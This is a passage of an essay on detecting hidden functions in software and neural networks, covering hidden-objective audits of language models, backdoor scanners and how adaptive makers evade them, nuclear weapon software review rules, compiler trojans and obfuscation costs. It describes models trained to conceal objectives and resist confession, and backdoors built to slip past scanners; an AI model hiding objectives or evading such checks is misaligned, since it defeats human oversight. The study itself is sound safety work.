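Researchers can test inspection on networks produced by ordinary training. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a blind auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

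This shows that inspectors with more access can succeed where others fail, but not that the weights alone are enough. Training data can contain plain descriptions of the hidden behaviour, and an inspector who receives only the finished network does not have that data.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour into a language model with 70 billion parameters in two ways, using example conversations that showed the behaviour or invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train separate copies of each version not to confess when questioned, which gave 56 models.

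The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a further model to write many varied openings, which the model being tested continued as plain text. It did not need access to the weights.

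Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less. On the models trained with documents and the weaker method of training against confessing, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On those trained with example conversations, they made almost no difference. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use a tool well even when its output contained relevant evidence.

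Their makers trained these models to withstand questioning, not white-box analysis, yet the white-box tools still trailed the best black-box ones. Stronger investigators may do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model by current standards. But every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and the investigator was told to find it, so the benchmark does not measure how often an inspector would raise a false alarm about a clean model. With a success rate of 58 per cent, a failed search is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

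### Whether single neurons can be read

White-box tools may have performed poorly because they look at the wrong parts of the network. For years, many researchers thought that neurons, the individual units in a layer, were too hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that split the neurons' activity into more meaningful pieces, but these gave the investigator little help in AuditBench.

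In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had counted only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, by its most generous measure.

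Many combinations that look arbitrary have a history. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computations takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron they studied responds to two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper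 and John the Evangelist, but adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well short descriptions capture a neuron's behaviour. A judge model that read only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity they studied raised the network's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. But they also report that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

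Critics mainly question whether readable neurons make the whole network readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons in 23 open models. For each piece of text, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number grew about twentyfold.

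The connections between neurons may also mislead a reader. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that a large weight can link two components that are never active together, which suggests a function that the network never uses. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the channel that carries information between layers, but not in the neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image model, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons.

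The high averages are encouraging for an inspector but leave a large gap. In a network with a million neurons, 2 per cent of the poles is 40,000, which is ample room for a hidden function. The tests also use ordinary text, where a trigger almost never appears. Switching off a neuron that responds only to a trigger would barely change the average error, so the test would count it as unimportant.

Researchers have had some success using neurons to find planted behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also studied models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, some through mechanisms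 that resemble backdoors. Ordinary training can therefore conceal something unintentionally.

Another example is a harmless trigger in the language model Gaperon-8B. During initial training, its developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced how the trigger works. The early layers detect the phrase, but the middle layers carry the signal in a form unrelated to the usual representation of language, so a standard test of the internal activity still indicated English well into the later layers. The researchers could follow the signal because they already knew the trigger.

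Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on nearer-term uses, such as catching misbehaviour as it happens and investigating incidents afterwards. These uses can succeed without a complete account of the network, but ruling out a hidden function by inspection would require one.

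### Scanning for backdoors

An inspector who wants a verdict on a network may not need to understand it. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years on this approach in its TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and independent testers ran them on networks that the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, compare the two main methods:

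- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the network. It is fast and works best on small networks when the inspector has others for comparison. On large, complex networks, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect reliably.
- **Trigger inversion** searches for an input that makes the network misbehave. It takes much more computing power, but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the networks grew.

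Detectors designed for one kind of network, such as image classifiers, often failed on other kinds. Inspectors also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a network develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these just like planted triggers, so finding one reveals a real problem but isn't evidence of sabotage.

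Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem. A trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and there are far too many possible texts to search. They conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for these models.

Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* has nevertheless had good results on language models. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of these examples, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and internal activity. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no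 false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

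Even an accurate detection rate can mislead. Suppose one submitted model in 100 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 36 out of every 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a one in 800 chance of having a backdoor. But that figure holds only if future makers use the same methods as the researchers who built the test models. If a maker knows a method that the scanner always misses, passing the scan is no evidence that the maker's models are free of backdoors.

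Inspectors can also wait for a hidden function to activate. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to switch to its hidden behaviour. In controlled tests, they ranked a triggered case above a normal one more than 99 per cent of the time. Some worked without examples of the trigger. This task is close to the inspector's task in Christiano and colleagues' game. The method is useful for monitoring, but it cannot show that a model has no hidden function before anyone uses it.

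### Makers who know the test

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a scanner first on ordinary backdoors and then on backdoors whose makers adapt to it. The scanner never runs the suspect model, but it needs the original model the suspect was trained from and about five clean models trained from the same original. It measures how strongly the changes in the early layers affect each token (a word or word fragment), then picks the token whose score is most unusual compared with the clean models.

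The scanner's scores must be corrected by comparison with clean models, because retraining tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the model learns. In one test, the uncorrected scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. With this correction, the scanner picked out part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. In one case, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it picked out the word "ledger" from 49,152 candidates.

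Khilar fixed the method in advance and then tried it on new triggers, which makes the result more convincing. But the models were small, with well under a billion parameters, and the task was simple and artificial. The scanner also finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the weights the scanner had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

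The scanner still found 12 of 14 triggers in one test and 10 of 12 in another when the models' makers took simple steps to avoid it. It found no triggers in 16 models made with one better-informed strategy or in eight made with a second. The second strategy left both the backdoor and the model's normal accuracy intact. Both strategies relied on knowing what the scanner measures and required no cryptography.

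The weights still contained evidence of the trigger. In all eight models that Khilar made with the second strategy, part of the trigger still ranked first in at least one location. The scanner missed it because it reports only the highest score across all locations, and other tokens now scored higher elsewhere. A scanner with a different rule might have found it, but a maker who knew the new rule could adapt again.

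Khilar connects these results to an argument by Kaneko that favours inspectors. A maker who plants a backdoor by training on doctored examples can succeed only if the network learns to recognise the trigger. Kaneko argues that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that is easy enough to learn this way. The argument covers only backdoors installed by training. A maker who computes or edits the weights directly can use triggers that no network would learn through training, and an inspector who receives only the finished weights may not be able to tell which method the maker used.

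## The view that weapon code must be written to be reviewed

An inspector who receives only finished weights has to work with whatever form the maker chose. The US Air Force instead tells developers how to write the software for its nuclear weapon systems, so that reviewers can follow the code and saboteurs have few places to hide anything. The rules appear in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020), a 60-page manual. The Air Force amended it in 2022 and has since begun to rewrite it, according to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*.

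The manual implements four standards that the Department of Defense sets for nuclear weapons. One requires measures to stop anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders, and another requires measures to prevent the same actions from happening by accident. The Air Force therefore has to plan for programmers' mistakes and for a programmer, supplier or intruder who tries to sabotage the software.

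### Critical Signals

The strictest rules apply to software that handles Critical Signals, which are actions or messages that help to ready a nuclear weapon for use or to make it safe again. They include the signals for authorising, prearming, arming, launching and releasing a weapon, and the safing command that reverses these steps. Each signal normally begins with a deliberate act by an authorised person, such as operating a switch, and ends with an action in the weapon system. It may pass through many processors, programs and data links on the way.

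Software on this path can endanger safety by producing or passing on an unauthorised signal, or by failing to deliver a safing command. The Air Force generally treats a launch signal's failure to get through as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem.

Some components on the path can do little harm. For example, a converter that changes an encrypted signal from one digital format to another without having the key cannot read the signal or forge one that the receiver would accept. The Department of the Air Force requires an analysis that traces every Critical Signal from the human action to the final effect and identifies what each component could do to it.

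Software that can create, change or validate a Critical Signal should go through the most demanding review, the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA). So should any software that shares unpartitioned memory with it, because a fault or hidden function in one program could overwrite the other's data. Developers can reduce the code that needs this review by putting the critical software on its own processor or in its own protected memory.

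### What the rules deny a saboteur

Reviewers evaluate the source code. They may consult diagrams and design documents, but may not base a decision on them alone. The Department of the Air Force wants all source code, including code that another program generated, to be "intelligible and easily audited". Developers may not use commercial or open-source software unless they have its source code and have fully reviewed it. A saboteur therefore cannot deliver a finished program with only a description of it, or excuse unreadable code by saying that a tool wrote it.

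The rule on generated code has become more important since 2020. Harper reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) that new Pentagon guidance on the practice came into force in September 2026. If an AI model writes C code for a nuclear weapon system, the code has to meet the same standard as a human programmer's. Reviewers can read the C code without understanding the model that wrote it.

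Developers must also divide the software by function, and define and limit how the parts interact. The lowest-level components that start or pass on a Critical Signal may do nothing else. This makes any unrelated line stand out, whereas a reader might miss it in a routine that also updates a display and keeps a log. Developers also have to trace each safety requirement to the individual functions that implement it, so a function that no requirement explains should attract attention.

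None of this would help if the program could change after the review, so the Air Force prohibits self-modifying code, which is software that alters its own instructions or those of another application. Memory protection supports the ban by letting the processor execute the area that holds instructions but not write to it, and write to the area that holds variables but not execute it. These measures prevent a saboteur from getting a harmless program approved and having it assemble the harmful part later from incoming data. Developers must also fill unused permanent memory with a known pattern that the system handles safely if it ever tries to execute it.

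The ban on unused code is particularly relevant to rare triggers. The preferred check is statement coverage, in which testers run the program while a tool records which statements have executed. In the earlier example of a program that misbehaves on one 64-bit number, a tester has almost no chance of finding the number, but the tool will show that the line "misbehave" has never run. The developer must then either remove the line or supply an input that runs it, which reveals the trigger. Code that is untestable by nature, such as some error handling, is exempt, but the developer must document the exception.

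Statement coverage also helps against the obfuscated password checks that Wee described. Such a check makes the password hard to find by reading the code, but a tester who does not know the password cannot run the instructions that follow a successful check, so the coverage tool will list them as unused.

Statement coverage shows only whether each statement has run at least once, though the Department of the Air Force calls it a "conclusive method" for proving that software has no unused code. A statement can run correctly in a thousand tests and still give a harmful result on an input that nobody tried. If a saboteur built a check for such an input into arithmetic that the program performs on every run, a coverage tool would report nothing unusual, and reviewers would have to notice a calculation with no apparent purpose.

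The Air Force bans global variables, which any part of the program can read or change, because two components could use one to work together. One component could set the variable under rare conditions, and the other could behave differently when it finds that value. Each could look reasonable when read alone. Without global variables, components have to pass information through inputs and outputs that reviewers can trace. The Air Force also bans variables that the program reads before giving them a value, because their contents depend on whatever was in memory before.

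The Air Force recommends only the programming languages Ada, C and C++ for new software. Developers need permission to use assembly language, which gives direct control of the processor but is harder to read. They must follow an established coding guideline and should use an automated tool to check that they have. Just-in-time compilation, which translates a program into machine instructions while it runs, is not acceptable because the instructions can vary from one run to the next. The weapon system might then execute different instructions from the ones reviewers approved.

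Further rules fix the program's memory layout, limit how deeply functions can call themselves and forbid requests for more memory after start-up. Rice's theorem does not apply to a program with these limits, but the program could still be very hard to analyse, so the Air Force also wants it to be intelligible.

One safeguard can work even if the reviewers miss something. The source code and configuration files must not contain the special pattern for the prearm signal in a directly usable form. The software may assemble this pattern only in response to an operator's action, and must overwrite it after sending it. A hidden routine that ran without the operator would therefore not find a ready-made prearm signal in the program.

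### A signal routine before and after

An invented example shows how the rules work together. Suppose a developer submits this routine:

```
global mode

handle(message):
    update_display(message)
    if message == RELEASE and switch_1 == ON and switch_2 == ON:
        send_release_signal()
    if mode == 7:
        run_as_program(message)
```

The first half looks sensible, since the routine sends the signal only when both switches are on. The last two lines might be a forgotten maintenance feature or a hidden function. Whether they can ever run depends on whether "mode" can equal 7. Any component in the system might change "mode", so the reviewer has to read them all. Even then the answer may depend on a complicated condition, and deciding whether it can ever be true is the satisfiability problem. If the condition is ever true, the routine will execute instructions that arrive in a message,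 which nobody can review in advance.

Under the Air Force's rules, the reviewer can send the routine back without answering these questions, for any of three reasons: it uses a global variable, it combines the display with a Critical Signal, and it runs incoming data as a program. If no test sets "mode" to 7, the routine also contains unused code, which is a fourth reason.

The developer moves the display to another component and submits a new version:

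```
send_release(action_1, action_2, state):
    if action_1 == CONFIRMED and action_2 == CONFIRMED
            and state == READY:
        send_release_signal()
        return SENT
    otherwise:
        notify_operator()
        return REFUSED
```

Everything that affects the decision now appears in one condition. The routine checks the system's state and the operator's actions before it sends the signal, and it notifies the operator if the check fails. The Air Force requires the lowest-level components that handle Critical Signals to do both. It also requires values such as READY to be distinctive patterns of 1s and 0s, so a fault that flips two bits cannot turn one valid value into another.

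Two tests are enough to run every statement, one in which the routine sends the signal and one in which it does not. A more careful tester would run eight tests, one for each combination of true and false across the three comparisons, and confirm that the routine sends the signal in only one of them.

If each input is a 32-bit number, there are 2⁹⁶ possible combinations. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 2.5 trillion years. The eight tests are enough only because a reader can see that the routine compares each input with a single constant and does nothing else with it. A tester given an obfuscated version would have no basis for trying only eight combinations.

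The reviewer still has to examine "send_release_signal", "notify_operator" and the code that supplies the three inputs. These should also be short, and the reviewer can examine them one at a time.

### How the cross-check works

The Air Force has a less demanding review, the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation, which assumes that any faults are unintentional. The NSCCA includes everything in that review and adds a search for sabotage. As the Department of the Air Force describes it, the process has these main steps:

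1. **Setting the requirements.** A team that is independent of the developer works out what the software must and must not do. It traces each requirement back to the safety rules and submits its plan to the Air Force Safety Center for approval.
2. **Preparing the checks.** The team designs its own procedures to look for sabotage and unintended actions. It gets its own copies of the compiler and other tools from the original suppliers.
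3. **Examining the software.** The team checks that the critical functions work correctly. It also has to verify that the system performs authorised functions only when it receives authorisation, "and nothing else".
4. **Running the software.** The team uses realistic data, and does the final verification on hardware equivalent to the production system or on a simulation that is demonstrably equivalent.
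5. **Rebuilding the program.** The team compiles the source code it has reviewed and compares the result, bit for bit, with the program that the developer delivered.
6. **Reporting problems.** The team reports every discrepancy it finds in the code, design or documentation. If one looks like sabotage, the report goes directly to the Safety Center.

The words "and nothing else" make the third step much harder than ordinary testing, which can show that the software does something it should. The team must also rule out misbehaviour on every input. It cannot try every input for most programs, so it has to combine tests with reasoning about the code, as in the eight-test example.

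The Air Force advises that running the software is more likely than analysis or inspection to reveal abnormal behaviour, particularly in complex systems. This is reasonable advice for ordinary faults, which often show up under realistic conditions. It helps less against a saboteur who chooses a trigger that no realistic test will contain, so readable source code matters more in that case.

The rebuild in the fifth step prevents the developer from showing reviewers clean source code but delivering a program compiled from something else. A one-megabyte program contains about eight million bits, and a single mismatch between the rebuilt and delivered programs requires an explanation. The comparison works only if compiling the same source always gives the same result, which is another reason for the Air Force to insist on reproducible compilation.

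The team may not tell the developer how it conducts its checks, and its reports on discrepancies should not reveal which procedure found them. Khilar's backdoor scanner shows why this secrecy is useful, since makers who knew enough about the scanner could avoid detection. But a saboteur may still guess the methods or learn them from someone, so secrecy protects less than a method that works even against people who know it.

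Approval covers one complete version of the software. Developers cannot send frequent updates straight to the critical software, as many technology companies do with their products, because the updates would bypass the independent team. Rebuilding a critical component with a different compiler also requires a new NSCCA.

### Who has to show what

Air Force reviewers may reject a harmless program because they cannot understand it, and the developer then has to rewrite it more clearly. The Air Force does not ask them to approve every harmless program and reject every harmful one, a task that indistinguishability obfuscation probably makes impossible.

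The rules explicitly place this burden on the supplier. The Department of the Air Force requires the office in charge of a weapon system to give reviewers all the data they need to verify compliance, and the data should be enough for a conclusive answer. If the reviewers cannot tell what part of the program does, the supplier has not met the requirement, and the reviewers do not have to show that the part is harmful.

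The manual does not mention obfuscation, but obfuscated code is neither intelligible nor easy to audit. Reviewers who follow the rules would therefore refuse it, even if the maker only wanted to protect a trade secret. As the customer, the Air Force can insist on seeing the source code.

This policy is easy to follow when a programmer can write the required function plainly. A few lines of C are enough to check two switches and relay a signal, so an honest developer has no technical need for obscure code. The policy would be much harder to follow for a task that nobody knows how to program readably.

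No theorem guarantees that code which meets all the rules is easy to analyse. A short C program with no global variables or unused statements can still multiply two large numbers, and it is hard to prove that two multipliers are equivalent. People must still judge whether code is "intelligible". The sentence on intelligible code also uses "should", whereas most of the specific prohibitions use "shall". A supplier that cannot comply with a requirement can apply for a deviation.

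The source review also has exceptions. The Air Force does not repeat the certification of software that the National Security Agency or the Department of Energy has produced and certified for its own equipment, as long as the software runs in the same environment. Developers also do not have to analyse the source code of a real-time operating system that meets certain conditions, such as having been on the market for at least five years with regular fixes and limited changes to its core. Long use by many customers helps reveal common faults, but it is weak evidence against a trigger that those customers would never encounter. An operating system is also a valuable target for a saboteur because it enforces the separation between other programs.

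### Readable code that deceives

Reviewers who can read every line of code may still not notice what is wrong with it. The Underhanded C Contest, founded by Scott Craver of Binghamton University, asks programmers to write innocent-looking C code with a hidden malicious function. The 2015 contest was about nuclear arms control and was held in partnership with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce the risk of attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Craver received more than 40 entries, according to *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016).

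The judges chose a program by Linus Åkesson of Sweden. They looked for brevity, readability and plausible deniability, meaning that the flaw could pass for an honest mistake, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. Craver called the winning code simple, short and readable, and said it showed how an inspector might mistake a fake warhead for a real one.

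This is a serious objection to any rule that relies on intelligible source code. A reviewer who finds obscure code at least knows to look more closely. Åkesson's program gave reviewers no reason to do so, and it was written in one of the three languages that the Air Force recommends.

However, the contest tested only whether code could pass an informal review. In an NSCCA, the team also runs the software, designs tests specifically to find sabotage, and can use automated tools to look for risky uses of the language. Plausible deniability also loses some of its value. It may protect the programmer from punishment, but the reviewers must report every discrepancy they find, and the developer must deal with any that affects safety, whether or not it was deliberate. The objection still applies to flaws the team never notices. The contest does not show how often this would happen, because the judges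 were looking for the most deceptive program and did not measure how many reviewers each entry would fool.

The NTI pointed out that no standards existed at the time for writing and reviewing code for arms control inspections, and that there was no consensus on how best to develop trusted software. The Air Force can impose one set of rules on all its developers, but two countries that distrust each other have no common authority to do the same.

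### Clean source and a corrupted compiler

Reviewers read source code, but the processor runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed that clean source code does not guarantee a clean program.

Thompson's argument starts with the fact that programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, and use an old version to build the new one. The old version can pass on information that no longer appears in the source. In his harmless example, a programmer specifies once, in the compiler's source, that the symbol for a vertical tab has the code 11. After that, the source can use the symbol without the number, because the existing compiler already contains the number and will copy it into its successor.

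A malicious change can survive in the same way. Thompson described a compiler that recognised the Unix login program and altered it to accept an extra password. The compiler also recognised its own source code and inserted both alterations into any new compiler built from that code. The programmer could then delete the change from the source, and someone who read the source code of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code. He had first read about the possibility in an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system.

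The Air Force's rules only partly address this threat. The Department of the Air Force does not require compilers to be certified. It says they should be mature products from reputable suppliers, and it may reject particular tools or suppliers based on threat information. It also requires developers to obtain compilers in a way that prevents anyone from inserting malicious code, such as a "blind buy", in which the seller does not know that the product will be used for a nuclear weapon system.

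A blind buy, in which the supplier does not know who the customer is, makes an attack like Thompson's harder. The supplier cannot prepare a special copy for that customer. It could corrupt every copy it sells, but discovery would be more likely. Like Thompson's, the corrupted compiler would also have to recognise the program it was going to alter, and the supplier may never have seen the weapon software.

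The rebuild at the end of the NSCCA also protects against tampering with the developer's copy of the compiler. The reviewers get their own copy from the original supplier, so their version of the program will differ from the one delivered. But both teams are supposed to use the same compiler, so if the supplier's original is corrupt, both copies can insert the same hidden function and the two programs will match.

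Reviewers could look for such an insertion by turning the machine instructions back into assembly language and comparing them with the source. The Air Force mentions this technique, but as a way to compare the delivered program with the rebuilt one. The Air Force is stricter about custom chips and requires reviewers to verify that the finished circuit is logically equivalent to the source code of its design. Chip designers do this kind of check with a miter, and it could reveal a change introduced by the design tools.

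David A. Wheeler proposed a more direct test for compilers, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2009 doctoral dissertation. An inspector who suspects compiler A and has its source code compiles that source with an unrelated compiler B, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If A was built from that source without alteration, and compilation is reproducible, the final program should match A bit for bit. A hidden alteration in A would cause a mismatch unless B produced the same one. Instead of trusting one compiler, the inspector makes the weaker assumption that two unrelated compilers do not share a hidden function. Because the test only checks A against its source code, the inspector must still review that source.

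The subtitle of Thompson's lecture suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important than trusting a statement that it is free of Trojan horses. The Air Force's rules on suppliers partly follow this advice, although a blind buy is useful because it requires less trust in the seller.

### Proving that code is correct

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that no test would include. The best-known example for an operating system is seL4, a small kernel that controls which programs can use the processor, memory and other resources. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's C code of about 8,700 lines always behaves as a formal specification requires. If the specification excludes some behaviour, no trigger can make the C code produce it.

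This is a much stronger result than statement coverage can provide. It could also catch the kind of deception that won the Underhanded C Contest, because a proof checker applies the exact rules of the language to innocent-looking lines that a reviewer may misread.

Even with the proof, a person has to review the specification to confirm that it contains nothing harmful and covers everything that matters. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code were correct. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein extended it to the machine instructions, which removed the assumption about the compiler for the code they covered. This is another answer to Thompson's objection, although the hardware still has to work as the proof assumes.

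The seL4 proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for every line of C, and the work specific to seL4 took about 11 person-years. The kernel's designers had kept it small and written it with the proof in mind. Formal proof therefore supports the Air Force's general approach, since it works best when the developer chooses a form that makes verification possible.

The Air Force does not require proofs of this kind. The manual often asks for activities that "prove" compliance, but it uses the word in the everyday sense and accepts tests, demonstrations, inspections and analysis. A proof would be especially useful for the real-time operating system, whose source code developers may otherwise leave unread.

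### Hardware simple enough to check

Even perfect software can give the wrong result on a processor with a hidden function. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) propose a way to reduce this risk in arms control. Before a country dismantles a warhead, their device would confirm that it is genuine by comparing a measurement of its gamma radiation with one from a trusted example.

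The host country needs to know that the device will not reveal secret details of the warhead's design, so the device may display only whether the object passes. But the inspecting country needs to know that this result is genuine. In *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser told Princeton Engineering that a country that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection can design the machine to always show a green light. After almost 30 years of research, no design had won wide acceptance.

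Many earlier devices used fairly complex computers. Kütt and Glaser's previous prototype ran Linux on an 866 MHz chip. For the new one they chose an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s with a 1 MHz 6502 processor. The 6502 has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Enthusiasts have photographed its circuits, reconstructed the complete design and built a large working copy out of individual transistors.

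The processor's age matters as much as its simplicity. Kütt and Glaser argue that its makers in the 1970s are very unlikely to have planted a hidden function that could defeat an inspection device nobody had yet designed. Unlike suppliers in a blind buy, from whom the customer conceals the purpose, these makers finished their work before the purpose existed.

The software takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory. It sorts about 262,000 radiation events into 12 energy ranges and calculates

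χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the number of events measured in range i and Tᵢ is the number expected from the trusted example. If the program expects 10,000 events in one range and measures 10,500, that range adds 25 to the total. The object fails if the total is above an agreed limit, which Kütt and Glaser set at 100 for their demonstration. In 150 measurements of a valid object and 150 of an invalid one, the totals were clearly different. Each measurement took two to three minutes.

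A program this small can still contain a hidden function. On the 6502, a comparison with one particular 64-bit number would take only about 60 bytes. But an inspector can realistically account for every one of 4,000 bytes, and would notice 60 that had no purpose. Kütt and Glaser wrote the program in assembly language, which the Air Force discourages because it is harder to read. But assembly helps in a program of this size, because each line corresponds closely to a machine instruction and no compiler is involved.

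The device is a prototype, and the tests used small radioactive sources in place of warheads. Its measuring circuits are newer than the computer and need separate inspection. An inspector would also have to confirm that the processor is an authentic 6502 and not a modern imitation. Kütt and Glaser plan to study whether high-resolution X-ray images can confirm this. They are also considering putting the program on punched cards, so that both sides can see the instructions.

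The safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends similar restraint for the systems that control nuclear forces. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, she argues that designers should minimize software where hardware is easier to vouch for and exclude technologies that nobody can vouch for, in which she includes AI.

The Department of the Air Force gives an example of how to limit the amount of software that safety depends on. A designer can place a small device between the main processor and the weapon's critical functions. The device only monitors a regular message from the processor and switches off all the critical functions if the message stops. The designer then needs less evidence that some of the complicated software on the main processor will never fail, because the much simpler device returns the system to a safe state if that software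 fails.

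## How far the hiding results rest on unproved assumptions and on impractical costs

Unlike a reviewer with the Air Force's authority, most inspectors can't send back a program because it is too hard to read, so they need to know whether its maker could use the hiding results in practice to hide a function from them. That depends on how much computation the constructions require and on whether the hardness assumptions behind them are true.

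### The running cost of iO

The best-understood forms of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) are far too slow to use. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, puts their running time above λ¹⁰, where λ is the security parameter, usually 100 or 120. If λ is 120, λ¹⁰ is about 6 × 10²⁰ steps, or roughly 20,000 years at a billion steps per second. That is a lower limit, and λ¹³ steps would take 34 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, writes that the actual running time of one of these schemes, if calculated, would exceed the lifetime of the universe.

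Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, traces the slowness to nesting. These schemes put one form of computation on encrypted data inside another, run the combination under ordinary fully homomorphic encryption once for each bit, and place the result inside another scheme. They then repeat the process for every bit of the input. Each layer multiplies the work of the layers inside it. The total work is still polynomial in λ, so theorists count the schemes as efficient.

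iO may come to need less computation. Buterin compares it with SNARKs, which are short proofs that someone has carried out a computation correctly. SNARKs were also possible but impractical in 2010, and researchers then removed one bottleneck after another. He thinks an obfuscated program that took a day to run on a powerful graphics processor would be good enough for many purposes. That would be too slow for a language model, which has to run once for every token it writes and would take about ten months to write a 300-token answer.

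### Diamond iO

Another way to reduce the computing resources that obfuscation needs is to accept newer assumptions, as the 2025 scheme Diamond iO does. Its obfuscated program contains an encrypted secret part, z. The user computes on the encrypted z and gets an encrypted answer. The difficulty is letting the user decrypt this answer without also letting them decrypt z.

Diamond iO solves this with a second layer of encodings. As Buterin explains, the encoding of a bit m on one wire of a circuit has the form s(B − mG) + e, where s is secret, B is a public matrix for that wire, G is a public matrix shared by all wires, and e is a small error. From the encodings on a gate's two input wires, the user can calculate an encoding for its output wire, whose matrix B is determined by the two input matrices. The matrix on the last wire therefore depends on every gate in the circuit. Decryption works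 only with one particular final matrix, so a user who runs any other circuit cannot decrypt the result.

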